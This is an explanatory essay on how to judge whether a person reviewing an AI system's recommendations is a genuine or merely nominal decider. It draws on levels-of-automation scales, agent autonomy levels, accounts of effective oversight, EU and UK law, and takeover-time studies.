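# How to Judge Whether a Decision Setting Can Keep a Human as the Real Decider

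## Levels of automation and the human's place in the loop

Automation means having a machine do some or all of the work a person used to do. The work may be physical, such as steering a ship, or it may be a decision, such as whether to pay a claim, which aircraft should turn, or which patient a doctor should see first. Organisations that hand part of a decision to an AI system usually keep a person somewhere in the process. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have spent almost half a century developing terms to describe that person's role.

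In a benefits office, an AI system might read each claim and recommend paying or refusing it. A clerk sees the recommendation and clicks "approve", and the payment goes out. On paper, the clerk decided. If the clerk read the file and agreed, they are a genuine decider, a person whose own informed judgement settles the outcome and could have settled it otherwise. If they had no time to open the file, they are a nominal decider, who signs off an outcome without being able to judge or change it. The click is the same in both cases, so finding out which kind of decider the clerk is first requires an exact description of what the system does and what it leaves to the clerk.

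### Ten levels

The best-known description goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Robots that could do the whole job alone did not exist, and nobody knew how to build them, so the practical problem was how much of each step to hand to a computer. The list in circulation today is a condensed version. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) contains it in roughly this form:

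| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Choosing among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking it or finding another |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
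| 6 | Acts after a limited time unless the person vetoes | Vetoing in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Reading the notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it selects to | Nothing reliable |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The clerk works at level 5. If the office replaced the approve button with a countdown that pays the claim unless somebody objects, the clerk would be working at level 6, even though the AI system and its recommendations would not change.

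Later writers shortened the 1978 list of levels and left out important details. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) goes back to the original table, which ran to three pages and had one column for the person's functions and another for the computer's, with arrows between them. The table's title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", so a level describes one step, and a job with many steps can have a different level at each. Researchers nevertheless applied the levels to whole systems and teams, and Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

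The wording at level 6 also changed. In the original, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while in the condensed list the person gets "a restricted time to veto". Veto periods of ten seconds and ten hours, for example, now both count as level 6, though they are very different for anyone who has to use the veto.

### Four stages

A machine can also take over some parts of a decision and leave others to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four parts: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A single system can automate each part to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

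The air traffic control tool below is an illustration that combines functions the National Research Council describes. A clearance is an instruction or permission that a controller gives to a pilot.

| Stage | What the tool does | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Removes from the display the aircraft it computes to be irrelevant | High |
| Analysing it | Works out the time to contact for each pair of aircraft and turns it into a priority score | High |
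| Selecting a decision | Suggests one clearance | Level 4 |
| Carrying it out | Nothing: the controller speaks the clearance over the radio | None |

The controller picks a clearance from a picture that the tool has already edited, so a rating based only on the decision would put the tool at level 4 and wrongly suggest that the controller is firmly in charge. If the filter has wrongly dropped an aircraft, the controller can't recover it by taking more care at the third stage. A milder design greys out the less relevant aircraft instead of hiding them, so the controller can still notice the mistake. Johnson and colleagues make the general point about the ten levels themselves. If the machine filters the options and the person has no other way of learning what they are, it is far from clear who holds the power, even though offering options seems a lesser function than selecting one.

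The clerk is in the same position if the AI system also summarises each claim and the clerk reads the summary instead of the file. A description of that office should then list high automation in gathering and analysing, level 5 in deciding, and full automation in paying.

### In, on and out of the loop

Laws and company policies seldom mention levels of automation. They refer instead to a human "in the loop", a phrase from control engineering, where a loop is the cycle of sensing, acting and sensing the result. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot take each action until that person approves it. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop when the machine acts and no one can step in before the action takes effect.

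Levels 2 to 5 put the person in the loop, and level 1 does so trivially, since there is no machine action to approve. Level 6 clearly puts the person on the loop. At level 7 the machine acts and then reports, so whether the person is on or out of the loop depends on how quickly the action takes effect. If a bank's system orders a transfer that clears overnight and reports it at once, an employee is on the loop until morning. If a system launches an interceptor missile and then reports the launch, the person is out of the loop because nobody can do anything about it by then. From level 8 upwards the person cannot count on hearing of the action, so these levels leave the person out of the loop unless someone happens to ask in time.

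The loop terms, like the levels of automation, apply to one step at a time. The air traffic controller above is in the loop for the clearance but out of it for the filtering of the display.

A fourth phrase, "human in command", refers to the wider role of deciding whether an organisation uses the system at all, for which purposes and within what limits, with the power to withdraw it. A hospital board that buys a triage program and reserves the right to switch it off is in command, even though no board member sees a patient's case. Humans can be in command at every level in the table, including the tenth, so a promise that they will remain in command does not guarantee that a human decides each case.

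Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" in a second sense, for an operator who has lost track of what is happening because the automation has been running without them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment with a dynamic control task, and treats intermediate levels of automation as a way to reduce such problems by keeping operators involved. A supervisor with a working stop button is on the loop by design, but may be out of the loop in this second sense by the third hour of an uneventful shift.

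### Scales for AI agents

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that takes actions using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Because agents carry out long chains of steps, newer scales grade the user's part in the whole task. Other writers have begun to adopt the scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) present in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and they name each of their five levels after the user's role. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and give the agent the same request five times, to help find out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

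| User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms and code while the user plans and does the research | Everything; the agent acts only when the user calls on it or agrees |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking the user for preferences and direction | Comment, pause the work and ask for changes, with no direct takeover |
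| 4. Approver | Does the research, stopping only for logins, access keys and sign-offs | Grant or refuse what the agent requests |
| 5. Observer | Produces the finished report alone | Read the activity log and switch the agent off |

The operator is in the loop throughout. The approver is in the loop for the few actions that trigger a request, and at best on the loop for the rest, including the choice of which datasets to trust. The observer is on the loop only while reading the log, and has only one coarse control available.

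Feng and colleagues note that a safety framework may rate a level 5 agent as more dangerous than a level 4 agent because only the level 5 agent can, for instance, earn money entirely by itself. They argue that the two pose similar risks if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do the same, and this reasoning applies well beyond agents. They also list how to keep approval from becoming meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4. Their proposed test of an agent's level does not solve that problem. The tester gives the agent a task with no help, then adds user involvement until the agent passes a chosen accuracy threshold, and assigns the level based on the amount of help. The test measures how much help the agent needs, but not whether the users it will meet in practice can provide it.

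Readers who compare scales should check whether each label refers to the human or the AI, because the same word can describe nearly opposite arrangements. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes one scale on which the AI is the consultant and takes part only when a human invokes it, and another, Feng's, on which the user is the consultant and the agent leads.

### Objections to the scales

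The levels have long had critics, partly because a single scale from "human does everything" to "machine does everything" implies that more control must mean less automation, and vice versa. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) replaces the scale with a grid that has human control on one axis and computer automation on the other. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, since there is no time for anyone to intervene. Playing the piano is high on control and low on automation, and a land mine is low on both. A surgical robot that lets a surgeon make finer incisions in hard-to-reach organs is high on both, a combination the single scale cannot represent.

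Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a 2013 report to the Federal Aviation Administration on how airlines use automated flight systems. Several airlines' policies had at first defined levels of automation as a rigid hierarchy. With experience, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the other features independently and in many combinations. The airlines then rewrote their policies to reflect this.

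Johnson and colleagues trace part of the confusion to the word autonomy, which can mean the ability to do a task without help or freedom from someone else's direction. A machine at level 6 may be able to do the entire task without help while remaining wholly subject to a person's orders, so it could defensibly be called fully autonomous, half autonomous or not autonomous at all. The critics do not agree on a replacement for the levels. Johnson and colleagues want designers to treat people and machines as a team and to chart what each needs from the other, but Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers are teammates.

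A more important objection, for anyone judging a particular setting, is that labels such as "approver" and "veto" describe what the design permits, not whether anybody can perform the role. Johnson and colleagues redraw level 6 as a chart of mutual needs, which lists what the person approving needs from the computer: an action to approve, the reasoning behind it and some indication of confidence. A screen that offers the approval button without the reasoning is at the same level on the scale as one that offers both. Shneiderman gives a more serious example, the Boeing 737 MAX, which suffered two fatal crashes. A diagram of the cockpit would have shown pilots on the loop, but the manual did not describe the aircraft's automated control system, and Boeing had not trained the pilots to switch to manual override.

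Evidence that the level of automation predicts how well people perform is weak outside the laboratory, so a defender of the scales can't rely on it to argue that people given a role will also be able to fill it. Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments and found that only four had used participants other than students. They added their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, then compared the rank correlations between the degree of automation and routine performance in the five studies. A correlation of 1 means that performance always rises with automation, and −1 means that it always falls. The five values were −0.816, 0, 0, 1 and 0. These results do not prove that levels have no effect, because there are only five studies and a rank correlation over a handful of levels can easily land on an extreme. But they do show that nobody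 can yet predict a professional's performance from the level of automation.

Kaber, whose paper prompted Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, accepts that the experimental results are inconsistent, but he still finds the scales useful and wants to refine them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he calls for descriptive accounts of how people actually respond at each level. Wickens maintains in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that a revised model of the trade-offs can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that refinement will help and would consider dropping the levels altogether. The dispute is mainly about designing new systems. Even a scale that predicted average performance perfectly would not show whether a particular clerk, with a particular caseload and screen, can tell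 a bad recommendation from a good one.

The scales are still useful for describing systems. "Human oversight" in a policy may mean anything from level 2 to level 8, and an organisation that writes down the level at each of the four stages has to specify which it means. The scales also help identify systems that need closer attention. For example, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, adopts Feng's five levels and requires stricter governance as autonomy rises.

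The level of automation can sometimes show that a person is not the real decider. Someone out of the loop does not decide the individual case, whatever their job title, although they may have decided earlier that the machine should handle such cases. For someone in or on the loop, the level does not show whether they really decide. That depends on facts that the levels leave out, including how much time the person has, how many cases arrive, whether they can check the advice, how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo it, and whether an opponent is trying to mislead or hurry them.

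## What it takes for a human to be the real decider

An assessor who knows that the benefits clerk works at level 5 knows which button the clerk can press, but not whether the clerk decides anything. To judge that, the assessor needs a standard that covers what the person can change, what they know, what state they are in and what they are trying to do. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most usable one. It was written for people who supervise AI systems to prevent harm, but it also fits anyone who approves or refuses a machine's recommendation.

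### Four conditions

On this account, an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A supervisor whose stop button does not work lacks it, and so does a reviewer whose objections the organisation routinely ignores. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective choices pseudo-options, as distinct from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line without good reason. The power needed depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button or manual controls, whereas a person overseeing university admissions software may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report the fault to the supplier.

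Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a problem and choose a remedy. The person has to understand roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. An operator with only a few seconds to respond to a warning will often fail this condition, because they have time to press the button but not to judge whether they should. The clerk who sees a recommendation without the claim behind it also fails it, however much time they have.

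Self-control means that the person can choose any of the available courses and then carry it out. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so uneventful that a normal person cannot stay focused, and severe lack of sleep has a similar effect. Speed alone does not remove self-control. If a worker slams the stop button by reflex just before a robot injures a colleague, Sterz and colleagues count that as a real decision, although they accept that others might not.

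Having fitting intentions means trying to do what the role is for. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees an admissions system and deliberately overturns its high rankings of people of colour. A more ordinary problem is conflicting goals, as when a manager has to guard against unfair hiring but also invite only the candidates who look best on paper. Requiring reviewers to write a report whenever they overrule the system can also make them less willing to overrule it.

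Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, and that effectiveness is responsibility plus fitting intentions. The racist overseer is a real decider because his own informed judgement settles the outcome. The university should remove him, but it cannot claim that the software rejected those applicants. Whether a person is the real decider therefore depends mostly on power, knowledge and self-control. Intentions still matter, because a reviewer who only wants to clear the queue may never form a judgement. An organisation that sets the quotas and demands the extra paperwork has helped to create that attitude, so it cannot blame the result on one lazy employee.

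Sterz and colleagues deliberately use vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" because different jobs need different amounts of each condition. They don't say how much is enough, so it is easier to use the list to show that a setting fails than to show that it passes.

### Whether anyone must judge the single case

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. Campaigners and many governments wanted such weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. The paper builds one from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. If the machine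 is treated as part of that process, two conditions follow, which the paper calls tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if either had been different. One example of failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking at the background, because most of the wolves in the photographs stood in snow. It gave good results, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A long run of correct answers therefore does not show that a system is tracking the right thing.

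Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. It fails if a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

Neither condition requires anyone to be present when the system acts. Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons argue that a human operator must make a decision close in time to each attack. Roorda disagrees, arguing that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that existing procedures achieve this, because commanders may not know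 everything they are officially required to know. A commander would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, whether it could obey the law of war in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with it and whether staff could switch it off at once.

Sterz and colleagues ask whether a particular person can see a risk coming and avert it. Their definition can also cover people further up the chain, so it overlaps a good deal with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account. The two accounts differ on a well-designed system that runs with nobody watching, which could satisfy tracking and tracing but have no effective overseer. They also treat wrongdoers differently. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war to carry out an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander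 is to blame. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, that commander has the wrong intentions and so is not an effective overseer.

Suppose a manager at the benefits office lets the AI system pay any claim under £100 without review if the claimant has never been overpaid. The manager decided the rule, and may well control the payments in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, but nobody decided any particular claim. That may be a sensible arrangement for small sums. It becomes misleading only if the office has a clerk click "approve" on each payment and then records the clerk as the decider.

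Deciding by rule works badly for unusual claims, whose facts the manager did not foresee. The system will judge such a claim by its surface features, as the classifier did with the husky, and nobody will be in a position to notice. So where people's circumstances vary and the outcome matters to them, a human decider must be able to judge the individual case.

### Finding where the decision is made

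Even if a person reviews every case, an earlier step may already have settled it. The Court of Justice of the European Union faced this problem in case C-634/21, about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency how it had assessed her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

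In December 2023 the Court rejected that argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The Court also said that the opposite reading would leave a gap in people's protection. The bank could not explain the score because it did not know how it was calculated, and the agency, which did know, would owe no explanation because it had not "decided" anything.

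The ruling does not make every score a decision, since a lender might give it modest weight beside the applicant's income and history. An assessor can find out whether a score decided the outcome by working backwards from the final effect. The list of steps should include the filters, rankings and summaries that staff think of as preparation, and the assessor should note which outcomes were still possible after each one. For example, a system might rank 400 job applicants and show a recruiter the top 20. The recruiter may choose carefully among the 20 and is then the real decider of who gets the job, but the other 380 were rejected before the recruiter opened the list. If any human decided their cases, it was whoever chose the ranking criteria and set the cut-off at 20, without seeing any applications.

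When a step only makes a suggestion, the reviewer can still choose any outcome. The assessor therefore has to ask whether the decision would have been different if the score had changed and the file had stayed the same, and whether it would have been different if the file had changed and the score had stayed the same. If decisions follow the score and hardly respond to the file, the score determines the outcome, even if no rule binds the reviewer to it. Sterz and colleagues describe how a judge who sees a high predicted risk of reoffending selectively notices evidence that fits the prediction, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

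### What the law asks for

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it, or where the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their case and contest the decision.

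The word "solely" gives organisations an incentive to add a nominal human, since a decision with a person in it appears to fall outside the article. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, token involvement does not count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The SCHUFA ruling closes off another route, in which one company computes the answer and a second company formally approves it. The United Kingdom rewrote its version of the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

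In a report of 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to act on that view and the practical means to do so in the time available. The committee also asks for stronger safeguards on automated decisions and for people to be told when AI can significantly affect them, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). None of this is law, and the government was expected to reply to the committee by 14 November 2026 (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor,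 2026, *AI & Human Rights*).

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed test. Article 14 requires makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence), interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with sufficient authority. Sterz and colleagues find causal power, epistemic access and self-control in these provisions, but almost nothing about intentions. They also point out that Article 14 lists understanding the system's output but not its input, although a reviewer who does not know the input will struggle to spot a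 bad result.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). For the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include employment decisions, credit checks and education, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers, they start on 2 August 2028. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU-wide test of human involvement for decisions about individuals.

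In draft guidelines, the European Commission interprets the Act to mean that an organisation cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who is unable to overturn its output. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks regulators will find this hard to check, because they can see that an organisation assigned and trained somebody but not whether that person could really have overridden the system. The Act and the four conditions require much the same thing, but appointment letters and training certificates are poor evidence that either has been met.

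### Why the acceptance rate settles nothing

Since capability is hard to observe, people turn to the easiest number to collect, which is how often reviewers accept the machine's advice. But even a very high rate does not prove rubber-stamping. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) shows why, with an experiment in which 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three and could earn a cash bonus for trading well. In one version of the game, an AI adviser drafted an offer that the player could send, edit or ignore. Of the adviser users who asked for a proposal, 70.6% sent it unchanged.

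Haste may explain some of that. Players had 60 seconds to make each offer, and the AI took more than ten of them to respond. But sending the draft was often a good idea. Among offers that led to a trade, those made with the adviser's help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, against 2.68 for those that players made alone. This comparison is weakened by the fact that players chose when to ask for help, and they may have asked when a good trade was easier to find. Players who edited the draft reduced the size of the trade more often than they increased it, and Zhu and colleagues describe the players as a "human filter" that diluted good proposals. The 70.6% could include many players who understood the draft and agreed with it, or very few.

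A low acceptance rate is no more informative than a high one. In another version of the game, players chose their own move and then received the AI's comments on it. When responding to someone else's offer, they kept their original answer 96% of the time, even if the AI recommended the opposite. That might show independent judgement or inattention to the comments.

A little arithmetic shows the problem. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the advice is right, *a* the rate at which a reviewer accepts right advice, and *b* the rate at which the reviewer accepts wrong advice. Then

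overall acceptance rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

In a hypothetical office, the advice is right 95% of the time. One reviewer reads every file and accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong advice, so *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Another reviewer never opens a file and refuses one case in twenty at random, so *a* and *b* are both 0.95. Both reviewers have an acceptance rate of 95%, but the first catches every mistake and the second catches one in twenty. Their values of *a* are close, so the difference that matters is in *b*. The office can measure *b* only with cases where somebody already knows the advice is wrong, for example because an auditor planted the error.

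### Responsibility without a choice

A setting that leaves a person no real choice also affects how responsible they feel. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

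Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The participants with one action also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the outcome. They still had a formal choice because they could reject the action, but doing so could not save the drone. Across all the groups, people rejected every available action in no more than 50 of about 2,800 decisions. The one-action group's position is close to that of the clerk, who can approve or refuse a single recommendation but may have nothing to put in its place.

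The participants were novices in a simulation, and they reported how responsible they felt, which is different from how responsible they were. Even so, the results are awkward for designers, because the AI system improved performance only when it removed the choice altogether. The group with one action made the best decisions, while the groups with two, four and six were about equally accurate. Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight should be mandatory in such a setting. They also warn that a designer could keep people feeling responsible by showing a second option that is no real alternative.

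Whatever the person feels, others may still blame them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Operators took this to mean that the valve was shut, and they received much of the blame for the accident.

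Assessors can look for a crumple zone before anything goes wrong by asking whom the organisation would hold to account for a bad outcome, then checking whether that person could have known about the problem and changed the result. If not, the signature is unfair to the person who gives it. It also does further harm, because after a failure the office will probably retrain or replace the clerk without fixing the screen that hid the file.

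People in such roles may still bear some responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a pilot whose collision-avoidance system takes over in an emergency. Before flying, the pilot ought to check, or have someone else check, whether the system will allow them to do what they should. A pilot who could have done this but did not may share the blame for being trapped later. But pilots cannot inspect everything, so designers have a duty to make the check possible. The clerk's opportunity to object comes when the office asks them to approve claims without seeing the files, and the office takes that opportunity away if it hides how the system reaches its recommendations.

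## Time: comparing the decision window with the time a person needs

A clerk who can open every file and is free to refuse any claim still decides nothing if the payment goes out before they finish reading. To find out whether a setting leaves enough time, an assessor compares two quantities. The decision window is the time between the moment a case calls for a decision and the moment when a decision can no longer make a difference. Review time is the time a competent person needs to notice, understand, judge and act on one case. Then

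time ratio = decision window ÷ review time

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper about AI systems that write, defend and attack software, proposes five tests of how much freedom such a system should have. One of them is the ratio of the decision window to the time a person needs. Ghanem concludes that if the ratio is below 1, nobody can properly approve each action, so the organisation must either let the system act within limits that a person has set in advance or not automate the action. The paper reports no experiment, but this part of the rule hardly needs one, since nobody can finish a review in less time than it takes. The ratio is hard to measure reliably because an organisation can easily make either quantity look better than it is.

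### Measuring the window

The real decision window runs from the moment a case reaches someone who can act on it to the last moment when an action would still take effect. The countdown on a reviewer's screen may show a different length of time. If a warning appears five seconds before a robot arm reaches a worker, and the arm takes two seconds to stop, the operator has three seconds to act. If a bank releases a transfer after a 60-second countdown but can recall it until midnight, the employee has until midnight, provided that recalling the money works.

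Windows also differ from case to case. Automated driving researchers call the window a time budget and count it from the car's request that the driver take over to the point where the car reaches the limit of what its automation can handle, so it depends on speed and distance. The suitable length varies too. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites an experiment in which seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. An assessor should therefore collect windows from many real cases and pay most attention to the shortest ones that occur regularly. Where emergencies are too rare for that, drills can help, and Ghanem recommends logging how long staff take to halt the system during them.

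Who set the deadline also matters. Physics determines how long a driver has before hitting a wall, but a 60-second limit on a bank transfer may be a setting that somebody chose and the bank can change.

### Measuring review time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a driver's response into perceiving a signal, processing it, choosing a response, getting hands and feet into position, and steering or braking. The sequence also fits desk work if the last two steps are combined. In an invented example, a bank's AI system flags a transfer as probable fraud but may block it only if an employee approves, and the money leaves after 60 seconds.

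| Step | What the employee does | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees the alert and turns to it | 15 |
| Understanding | Opens the account history and works out why the transfer looks odd | 90 |
| Judging | Decides between fraud and an unusual but honest payment | 20 |
| Acting | Selects "block" or "release" and confirms | 10 |
| Total | | 135 |

The employee has 60 seconds to decide but needs 135, a ratio of 0.44, so the bank cannot have a person genuinely approve each case. A louder alert and a bigger button would not help, because understanding the case alone takes 90 seconds. But the employee can notice the alert and click in 25 seconds, so the bank's records will show an on-time human approval for every transfer.

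A ratio slightly above 1 can still leave too little time for many reviews. Ghanem suggests auditing the median review time against the window, but if the median just fits, almost half of the reviews will be unfinished. Some reviews can also take far longer than the median. Liang and colleagues report that drivers' response times typically have a long tail of people who need far more time than the average. Suppose the bank extends its window to 150 seconds, which gives a ratio of 1.11 for the ordinary transfer. A transfer that involves several linked accounts might need 300 seconds, for a ratio of 0.5, and a careful reader is probably most useful on complicated transfers. It is safer to divide the window by the time within which nearly all competent reviews finish. Even that ratio assumes the employee can start the review as soon as the alert arrives.

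To measure review time, an assessor can give competent reviewers past cases whose right answers are now known, let them work without a deadline, and count only the reviews that reach the right answer. The reviewers should follow the procedure they will use in practice. Ghanem, for example, wants them to record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. This protects their independence, but they can't save time by starting from the machine's answer, so the measurement has to include this step.

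### Why a watcher needs longer than a doer

Review time also depends on what the person was doing before the case arrived. A supervisor who has lost track of what the machine is doing has to catch up before deciding. Human-factors researchers call the resulting delays and mistakes the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

The classic account is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants that ran automatically until something went wrong. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. This gave them time to form predictions and provisional decisions, which they could not do from a glance at the dials. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has had no such preparation, and Bainbridge concludes that they can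 act quickly only on minimum information. If diagnosing a fault takes two minutes (an invented figure) and the operator first needs 15 minutes to understand what the process is doing, the review may take about 17 minutes.

Watching also affects the other steps. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened, so noticing takes longer or fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can copy down the numbers without taking them in. Operators become worse at acting too, because manual skills fade without use. A formerly expert operator may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether the fault is in the plant or in their own adjustment. They have to act when the plant is probably in an unusual state and needs more skill than normal.

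In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested this problem by giving people a navigation task and an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human experts) that could do part or all of it. After the system failed, people with a poor grasp of the situation took longer to decide, and that grasp depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. In the later experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, operators also recovered better from failures if they had been doing part of the task themselves. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), a driving simulator study, drivers supervising the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than drivers in manual control, and were closer to a collision when they did. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*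 (2022) attributes such delays largely to drivers losing track of both the road and the automation, and notes that a sudden failure may not leave time to regain awareness of either.

The effect is probably weaker for the benefits clerk, whose cases are separate and whose files do not change while the clerk reads them. It should be strongest where the situation keeps developing, as in a plant, a cockpit or a network under attack. In those settings, an assessor should time people who have just spent a long, uneventful spell supervising the system, because timing them fresh from manual work would make the ratio look too good.

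### What the takeover experiments found

Automated driving has produced the largest set of measurements. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator, sometimes reading or watching a video, while the car drives itself. The car then signals the driver to take over, for instance because crashed vehicles are blocking the lane, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to steer or brake.

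Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 such studies. Liang and colleagues report that these averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when the signal was a sound or a vibration. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down, but age had no consistent effect. In one of the fastest experiments, drivers braked for an obvious red stop sign after an average of 0.87 seconds. In the slowest, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took an average of 19.8 seconds.

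That contrast suggests people partly adjust their speed to the time they have. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern across experiments. Drivers with a three-second budget took 1.14 seconds on average, and those with seven seconds took 3.04. An organisation therefore can't use its own activity logs to work out how long a review needs, because staff who have 60 seconds per case will finish within 60 seconds even if the case needs 135.

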